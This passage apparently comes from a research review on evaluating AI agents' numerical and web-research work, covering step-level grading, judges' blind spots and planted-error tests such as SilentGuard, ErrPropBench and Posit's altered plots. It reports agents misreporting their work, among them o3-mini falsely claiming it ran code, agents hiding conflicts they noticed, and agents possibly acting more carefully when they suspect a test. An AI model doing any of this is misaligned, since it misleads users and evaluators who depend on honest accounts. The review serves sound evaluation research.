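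GPT-4.1 found the right total, 46, but scored 84 out of 100 for procedure because it added the five numbers without running code. GPT-4.1 mini scored 97 but gave a wrong answer because it made a mistake in working out which drivers counted. The checklist was most useful for o3-mini, which scored 25, because the wrong answer alone would not have shown that the model got the race wrong and then falsely reported running code to add up the points.

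Gritta and colleagues argue that in medicine or law, users may need an agent to follow an approved method even when a shortcut works. That requirement is reasonable for a hospital's dosing calculation, but for a one-off estimate it is hard to justify penalising correct mental arithmetic more heavily than a wrong list of drivers.

Worse, matching an agent's values with those in a reference solution can put the blame on a correct step. In the Grand Canyon estimate, the reference solution starts with 4.10 billion tonnes of cement and then uses 346 kilograms of cement per cubic metre. The model mistakenly started with 4.18 billion tonnes of "concrete" and then used 2,400 kilograms per cubic metre, which is correct for concrete. A grader that compared only the numbers, in order, would accept the first step, which is only 2% off, and reject the second as seven times too high.

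The grader has to compare each value with the true figure for the quantity the agent says it represents. Different tests still catch different errors. The table shows the results of applying four tests to the model's figure, which came from memory, and to the International Renewable Energy Agency's mistaken figure, which an agent might have found by searching.

| Test of the starting value | 4.18 billion tonnes, from memory | 4.9 billion tonnes, from the agency's page |
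|---|---|---|
| Is it close to the reference solution's first number? | Yes, 2% too high | Roughly, 20% too high |
| Do the later steps follow from it? | Yes | Yes |
| Does a source in the run record support it? | No | Yes |
| Does it agree with an independent figure for the mass of the world's concrete? | No | No |

DRIFT and the study of six research agents rely mainly on the third test. They would have a good chance of catching the number from memory, but they would probably miss the mistake in using the agency's figure, because the page does give that figure for concrete. Only the fourth test catches both mistakes, and it requires information from outside the record.

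Evaluators could allow for several routes by collecting reference values for many related quantities and grading whichever ones an agent uses. For the canyon, the quantities might be the mass of cement, the mass of concrete and the volume of concrete. This takes more work than writing one solution, and an agent may still choose a quantity that has no reference value.

### Hindsight and shared blind spots

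The experts who labelled Wang and colleagues' records could see the correct answer on screen. This helped them find real mistakes, but it may also have changed what they counted as a mistake. In the snooker case, they labelled the agent's first choice of match as premature. If the match had been right, they might have called the same choice a sensible hypothesis.

This kind of hindsight would make errors look more common in failed runs and less common in successful ones, so it may explain part of the gap between 97.3% and 36.9%. For the 1,000 benchmark records, the researchers kept only errors verifiable from the record itself, but the two percentages come from all 2,790 runs. Asking a second group of experts to label some records without seeing the answers would show how much the labels depend on hindsight.

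The experts also started from errors that language models had proposed. They could add others, but people who spend hours reviewing suggestions may look less carefully at unflagged segments. The experts were therefore more likely to miss an error that both models had missed.

An automatic judge with no human to correct it may accept an agent's wrong figure because both learned it from similar text. Chen's mathematics test, in which 67 models all failed on the same 17 problems, suggests that this could happen often, but none of these step-level studies measured it. TELBench's data would allow a first test, because Gemini 2.5 Pro served as both an agent and an auditor. Researchers could check whether it misses more errors in its own runs than in those of GPT-5 and Claude.

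Judges can also believe an agent's account of its own work. In the essay case, many of the auditors without DRIFT found no errors. Wang and colleagues suspect that the correct answer influenced these auditors. But nobody had told the auditors that the answer was correct, so they may instead have trusted the agent's statement that it had verified everything.

The instructions to a judge can make it even more lenient. Zhan and colleagues told their judge to treat ambiguous claims as supported, and allowed it to accept claims that no page supported if it classed them as common knowledge or reasonable inferences. A model that has wrongly learned that the world makes about 4 billion tonnes of concrete a year might accept that figure as common knowledge.

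Before the judging starts, their software also discards claims that contain words such as "may", "likely" or "seems". One example in its instructions is the claim that an approach "likely improved performance by 15%", which the software leaves ungraded. This is a serious gap for numerical estimates, because a careful agent hedges its least certain inputs, which most need checking.

Small changes to the instructions can have large effects. When two experts first reviewed the software's output on 20 run records, they disagreed with it on 71% of the items. After three rounds of review and correction, this fell to 4%. The experts appear to have used the same 20 records throughout, so the error rate on new records may be higher.

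### Values that nobody can grade

When scoring each step, a grader who only reads the record of an agent's run can't score an intermediate value that the agent didn't print. A judge that can rerun the agent's files, like the one Fei and colleagues used, can recover the missing values, and tools such as RADAR record each operation.

Commercial products often show much less of their work, so Zhan and colleagues had to reconstruct most of their records from the web pages that users see. Grok's pages did not include its plans, and only three of the six agents showed enough intermediate work for the analysis of how errors spread.

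Missing log records can also look like misconduct. In the essay case, the experts labelled the sub-agent's count as unsupported partly because they found no tool calls behind it. The sub-agent may have made the number up, or it may have searched properly and the framework failed to log the searches. Wang and colleagues mention that real logs can have missing records, and they tried to exclude such runs from their benchmark.

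One remedy is to make the agent write out each intermediate value, as the DeepSynth team did, but this can change how the agent works. It might plan more carefully, notice an odd value or choose a method that is easier to explain. It can also produce worse estimates. The small models Fortuna and Bertalanič tested made larger errors when they had to list the factors of an estimate.

In Dutta and Moharir's experiment on database queries, accuracy rose from 20% with the query alone to 22% with a summary and 24% with a contract, but with only 100 questions, these differences could easily be due to chance. The prompts had a larger effect on the consistency of the record. With the summary prompt, 83 queries ran, but the answer followed from both the query and the model's own summary in only 67 cases. An agent's description of its steps may therefore not match the calculation it ran.

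When an agent calculates in code, evaluators can get the intermediate values without asking the agent for them. After the agent finishes, they can rerun its saved script with extra lines that print every intermediate value. This can't influence the original run, and it shows what the program computed even if the agent reported something different. It doesn't help with numbers that the model worked out without code, as GPT-4.1 did with the race points.

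## What happens when testers plant an error on purpose?

Testers can plant an error by changing a figure on a page, in a tool's output or in a message between agents, and then follow what the agent does with it. They know the true value and the step where they introduced the false one, so they don't have to work out afterwards where the run went wrong.

### A known fault and a clean control

In the basic design, testers give a model each task twice, once with a planted error and once without. Suppose an agent gets 70 of 100 tasks right on clean data and 40 right when one input is false. It fails 30 tasks even on clean data, and the planted error accounts for about 30 more failures. DeepSynth had no clean run for comparison, so its failure rates combine errors carried over from earlier steps with failures on steps the models could not have done even with correct inputs.

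To separate the effect of a planted fault from a model's ordinary errors, *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) planted faults only in tasks that the same model had already solved without them. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) asked each question three times without tools. If a model was right at least twice and then gave the planted answer, it had accepted the tool's output over an answer it could get right by itself. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) also checked whether the right answer could still be found. In all 119 tasks where the planted value clearly changed the conclusion, a script could recover the right answer from the raw data. This check matters because a wrong answer is weak evidence of carelessness if the model had no way to find the right one.

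Comparing runs with and without a fault can still mislead if some runs are more likely to receive one. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave eight models school word problems and a calculator that returned a wrong result 15% of the time. Models made more calls when they struggled, so those runs received more faults. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, runs with a fault were about 26 percentage points less accurate than runs without one. The gap was only 8.4 points when runs were grouped by whether the first call was faulty, which depends only on chance. One pair of runs per task is also too few, because when gpt-oss-20b was rerun on identical questions, its answers switched between right and wrong 8% of the time.

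Testers need to score separately whether the agent notices the fault, whether it tells the user, and whether it changes its answer. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and Claude Opus 4.8 used 6 instead. It didn't repeat the calculation or mention the discrepancy, and its final answer was right. Opus silently replaced the false value in this way for 260 of the 460 faults the researchers could trace, and Mistral Large 3 did so for 201 of 237. Scoring only the final answer would count these as successes, and a detector that looks for repeated calculations would find no check.

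Noticing is the hardest of the three to score. Two people who read the same run records agreed on whether the agent had verified a result only slightly more often than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa of 0.29).

### False values that the agent looked up

The models in the calculator test often caught the calculator's errors because small sums are easy to redo. Adeniji and colleagues also gave five of the models chemistry questions that depended on looking up molecular energies. The models used a false value from a lookup in 681 of 702 traceable cases (97%), and ran a faulty lookup again in only 2 of 718 cases. Accuracy was 2 to 4% when the first lookup returned a false value, compared with 75 to 86% when it returned a true one.

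The agents had no second source for these energies, so the result shows how completely a wrong input passes through a calculation, not how often agents ignore contrary evidence. Their use of wrong calculator results is harder to excuse, because they could have rerun a calculation at any time. They used these results in 11% of traceable cases on the word problems and 63% on the chemistry questions, where no model ever reran a faulty calculation. The planted errors differed somewhat between the two tasks, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

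Yang and colleagues tested something closer to ordinary web research by rewriting live search results before the agent saw them. They replaced the true answer with a plausible alternative, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one. On average, 14 models gave the planted answer in 68.0% of cases, and in 56.4% of the cases where they could answer correctly without searching. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 took a smaller version of the test and gave the planted answer about half the time.

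Some tasks required the agent to find a fact, by searching or by asking a sub-agent, and then use it in a calculation. When the tools returned correct results, six models got over 98% of these tasks right. When testers planted plausible errors in both the fact and the calculator's output, the models got 20 to 26% right.

The agents rarely warned the user about the planted errors. In the single-tool search and calculation tests, only 4.2% of the answers that contained a planted value included a warning about it. Yet two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in their written reasoning in 88% and 96% of the calculation runs where they then gave the false result. A test that scored only the answer would not distinguish these runs from ones where the reasoning mentioned no conflict.

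The timing of contrary evidence also matters. In one of He and colleagues' tests, an airline's booking tool reported that it had changed a reservation when it hadn't. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of those, the agent never read anything that contradicted the report, and in 27 it did so too late. In only 17 had the agent already seen the unchanged reservation and relied on the report anyway. In most of the other 84, the agent failed to look for contrary evidence.

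### Data services that ignore part of the question

An agent that counts records in a public database depends on an API, a service that answers requests from programs. To measure how often these services fail without an error message, Dip and colleagues sent 15 public research APIs mistaken requests that an agent might make. Eleven of them answered at least one mistake with a normal-looking but wrong result. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole collection. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct number. Some APIs ignored a misspelled date or returned fewer records per page than requested without saying so.

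To see what agents do with such results, the researchers built a catalogue of 400 invented records. In each of the 36 tasks, an agent has to find how many records meet two or three conditions, such as tumour samples that passed quality control. In the faulty versions, the service might drop a condition, treat "and" as "or", or add one to every count. It repeats the fault on every call, so repeating the query doesn't help. Seven open models, including Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b, got 84.9% of the tasks right without the faults. With the faults, they gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time.

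SilentGuard, the researchers' remedy, adds checks to the software that runs the agent's tool calls. After each count, the software sends extra queries to test, for every condition in the request, whether the number of records that meet it plus the number that don't equals the total. Suppose there are 90 tumour samples, of which 60 passed quality control and 30 failed. If the service adds one to every count, it returns 61 and 31, which add up to 92, but it gives 91 as the total. The software can detect this mismatch without having the correct count.

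The software can also reject a filter name that isn't in the service's published list, or change a filter's value and check whether the count changes. If the request returns a list of records, the software can check whether each one meets the conditions.

When a result fails a check, the software tries once more. If the result fails an exact check again, the software removes the number before the agent can use it and tells the agent to query differently or answer that the count cannot be determined. The software also rejects any answer based on an unchecked count. Some checks rely only on patterns learned from earlier clean responses and may raise false alarms, so failing one of these produces a warning instead.

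| Treatment of a failed count (average of seven models) | Wrong | Correct | No number given | Correct on clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Warning | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warning, with permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard withholds the count | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

The agents noticed the warnings but usually gave the number anyway. They reported complete confidence (1.00) on clean runs and 0.43 after a warning. They mentioned the warning in two in five of their wrong answers.

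SilentGuard's improvement came from abstaining, since the share of correct answers fell too. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common faults are. The researchers calculate that if a quarter of tasks had a fault, unguarded agents would answer 90% of tasks and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. With SilentGuard, they would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those wrong.

Without protection, the frontier models in the study were no safer than the open models. GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers in 89.4% of the faulty runs, more than the open models' average. A warning cut this to 11.3%, but two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, were still wrong more than half the time. When the researchers told all three to run the check themselves, their wrong answers fell to 4.5%, but they got only 20.4% of the clean tasks right, down from 92.1%. Withholding the count reduced wrong answers to at most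 1.4% for each model, and the three got 98.1% of the clean tasks right.

Agents can sometimes recover the right number if the check tells them what went wrong. In a test on nine real APIs, the researchers gave agents documentation with one wrong filter name. SilentGuard rejected the wrong name and listed the valid ones, so on many of the APIs the agent could pick the right filter and try again. This cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%.

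Automatic repair is riskier. One method got 57.3% of the faulty counts right on the kinds of fault it was built for. On 216 tasks with new kinds of fault, it released 102 wrong counts, 49 of which it had marked as verified. SilentGuard released 53 wrong counts on the same tasks, all because the fault left the totals consistent.

Consistency checks can miss many errors in web research. If a page gives the world's cement production but labels it concrete, the agent has no second query whose result must be consistent with that figure, and any check that uses only the page will miss the error.

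### Following a small change through a team of agents

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to a planted error when several agents pass messages to one another. Their benchmark, ErrPropBench-10, has 1,500 questions in ten groups. Seven groups cover subjects such as DNA and the Roman Empire, and the other three require combining facts from several documents.

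A language model plants a factual error by making the smallest natural-sounding change it can to a text, such as changing a date or quantity. The team of agents then answers the same question twice, once with the original text and once with the altered one. A judging model compares each agent's input and output across the two runs. It scores the difference from 0 to 1 for each of four kinds of error, including false facts and invented content.

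An error in a shared text reduced accuracy far more than an error that reached one agent. The researchers tested three Qwen models in six kinds of team on questions from HotpotQA, one of the three multi-document sets. When the false text went to every agent that used the shared input, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When an error reached only one agent, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. So agents with good information can often outweigh one with bad information, but a team has much less protection when its agents share the same false text.

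REPA, the researchers' model of how errors spread, uses measurements of each agent to predict how much the final output will change. Suppose a planted edit creates a difference of 0.8 in the first agent's input, and that agent usually passes on half of it. Its output then differs by 0.4. A second agent passes on three quarters of that, so its output differs by 0.3. The last agent reads both agents' messages and passes on half of each difference, so REPA predicts a difference of 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35 in the final output.

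These numbers are invented, but the method is the same:

predicted final difference = sum over all routes of (initial difference × the factors along the route)

The full version uses a grid of factors for each agent, because one kind of error can turn into another. It also estimates separately how messages combine into an agent's input and how the agent responds to that input. The researchers fit the factors on one set of questions and use them to predict the results on another.

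REPA ranked the test conditions well by how much the error would spread. On the three models, the rank correlation between its predictions and the measured changes was 0.83 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A simpler method that predicted the final difference directly from the initial one averaged 0.47. Across the ten groups of questions, REPA's correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

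REPA was much less accurate at predicting the size of the change. Its average error on the three models was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely better than the simpler method's 0.25 to 0.26. It also predicts how much the text will change, which is different from the chance that the answer will be wrong, because a small change in wording can make a number wrong and a long rewrite may leave it intact.

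REPA's arithmetic also fits numerical estimates imperfectly. None of its factors can be negative, so differences that arrive by separate routes add up and never cancel. Its prediction also doubles when the initial difference doubles, whereas an agent may accept a figure that is 20% too high and reject one that is ten times too high. The test covered only three Qwen models working without search. The judging model was given information about the planted error and told not to use it as evidence, but that information may still have influenced its scores.

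### Altered plots and imputed data

Posit, a company that makes data analysis software, tested whether agents notice when data look wrong. In *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, Couch and Altman (2025) secretly altered well-known datasets. In a table of cars, they subtracted each car's horsepower from the highest horsepower in the table, so the plot showed fuel efficiency rising with horsepower. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each plotted the data and reported that efficiency fell as horsepower rose.

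The control condition used generic column names, which gave no hint of what the plots should show. The models described 67 to 85% of these plots correctly, so they could read a plot well enough. On the altered datasets, Gemini scored 9% and Claude 12%. In a milder version, with invented data on subjects such as study time and exam scores, the three models got 50 to 65% right.

Extra reasoning, private notes and having another model describe the plot first hardly helped on the altered datasets. When the testers began the model's reply with the correct description, the model went on to contradict it. In June, Couch and Altman (2026) reported in *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* that newer models did much better. GPT-5.2 had scored 33% on the altered datasets in December 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 73%. The test had been public for months by then, so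 some models may have recognised it.

Posit followed this with a harder test, bluffbench2, in July 2026. The planted faults resemble ordinary data problems, such as a stuck sensor, a bad join or mixed units. In one example, someone has filled in a hospital site's missing cholesterol values from a formula, and those points lie exactly on a line. The agent first does some unrelated work, then plots the data. It gets a full point for mentioning the fault unprompted and half a point for mentioning it only when asked what the plot shows.

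The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 16%. The models reliably mentioned more obvious versions of the faults, so Posit thinks they mostly failed to see the subtler ones. Agents were also less likely to notice the faults when they had plotted a fitted line, which can hide points that lie on it.

The low score is less alarming for numerical work than it looks, because an agent doesn't have to find imputed values by eye. It can fit the line in code and count the points that lie exactly on it. But the agent has to think of doing this, and bluffbench2 doesn't measure how often agents would.

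### An illustrative test for a web-based estimate

None of these studies tests a full estimate built from conflicting web pages. The following design, which uses invented figures, illustrates how testers might do it.

Testers ask an agent how much a city spends each year on electricity for its street lights. A good estimate is 60,000 lamps × 400 kilowatt-hours each × $0.15 per kilowatt-hour = $3.6 million. The testers store copies of the relevant pages and, in a newspaper article, change 60,000 lamps to 600,000. An agent that relies on the article will get $36 million. The city's equipment register still lists 60,000 lamps, and the agent can find it with an ordinary search.

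| Version | Lamps in the article | Lamps in the register | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60,000 | 60,000 | Measures general ability and false alarms |
| Contradicted | 600,000 | 60,000 | Measures the response to conflicting sources |
| Uncontradicted | 600,000 | Register not available | Measures how far the error spreads when only its implausibility can expose it |

The second source has to be reliable enough to show which figure is correct. Another newspaper article with the lower figure would give the agent a reason to keep looking, but no strong reason to prefer either figure. The register must also cover the same lamps in the same year.

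The testers give each run three scores:

- **Noticing:** the run record shows that the agent compared the two figures, or found 600,000 implausible for a city of that size, before it finished.
- **Reporting:** the final answer tells the user that the sources disagree.
- **Correcting:** the calculation uses 60,000 lamps and the answer is close to $3.6 million.

An agent that answers "$36 million, although the city's register lists a tenth as many lamps" gets credit for noticing and reporting the error but not for correcting it. One that answers "$3.6 million" without comment gets credit for correcting the error but not for reporting it. If an agent answers that it can't determine the cost, the testers should record that separately, because counting abstentions as either right or wrong would greatly change SilentGuard's results.

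Testers should also record which pages the agent opened, and when. An agent that goes straight to the register never sees the planted error, so its correct answer doesn't show that it would have caught the error. In the chemistry test, agents often avoided a faulty search tool by skipping the step that used it. Suppose 100 agents open the altered article, 50 of them also read the register before calculating, and 40 of those correct the figure. The overall rate of correction is 40%, but it is 80% among agents that saw the contradiction in time. Users learn more about the product from the overall rate, but developers can see from the higher rate that the agent mainly needs to look for more sources.

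A real test would need many such questions and several runs of each version. In half of the questions, the planted figure should be ten times too low, so that an agent can't pass by always choosing the smaller number. Smaller errors would also be worth testing. When Yang and colleagues altered a code tool's numbers by up to a factor of two, agents adopted 35.5% of the false results. When the factor was between 2 and about 100, they adopted 24.5%, even though half of the altered numbers also had the wrong sign.

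### How planted errors differ from real ones

A high failure rate in a planted-error test doesn't mean users will see wrong answers that often. If agents accept 70% of tenfold errors but only one source in 50 contains one, about 1.4% of sources will mislead them in this way. Testers choose how often a fault occurs, so its natural frequency has to be measured separately. Dip and colleagues began to do this by probing real APIs, but they found only some of their planted faults there. They modelled others, such as adding one to every count, on known kinds of bug.

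Testers also usually change one figure and leave the surrounding evidence intact, while a real mistake, such as the cement figures mislabelled as concrete, may have spread to several pages before the agent starts. An agent that does well when one page is wrong may still fail when most pages are wrong.

Planting faults only in tasks the agent can already do makes the effect of the fault clear, but it leaves out the hardest tasks, where an agent is least able to judge what a sensible answer looks like.

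Finally, an agent may suspect a test and behave more carefully than usual. Couch and Altman raise this possibility for their altered datasets, which are famous enough for a mismatch to look deliberate. Posit later found that similar tricks also failed to fool the newer models in longer, more realistic sessions, which makes memorisation a less likely explanation for the improvement. Testers can partly check for suspicion by comparing the clean runs with ordinary use. If agents look up second sources much more often in the clean runs than when ordinary users ask similar questions, the test probably overstates how well they would catch an error in real use.
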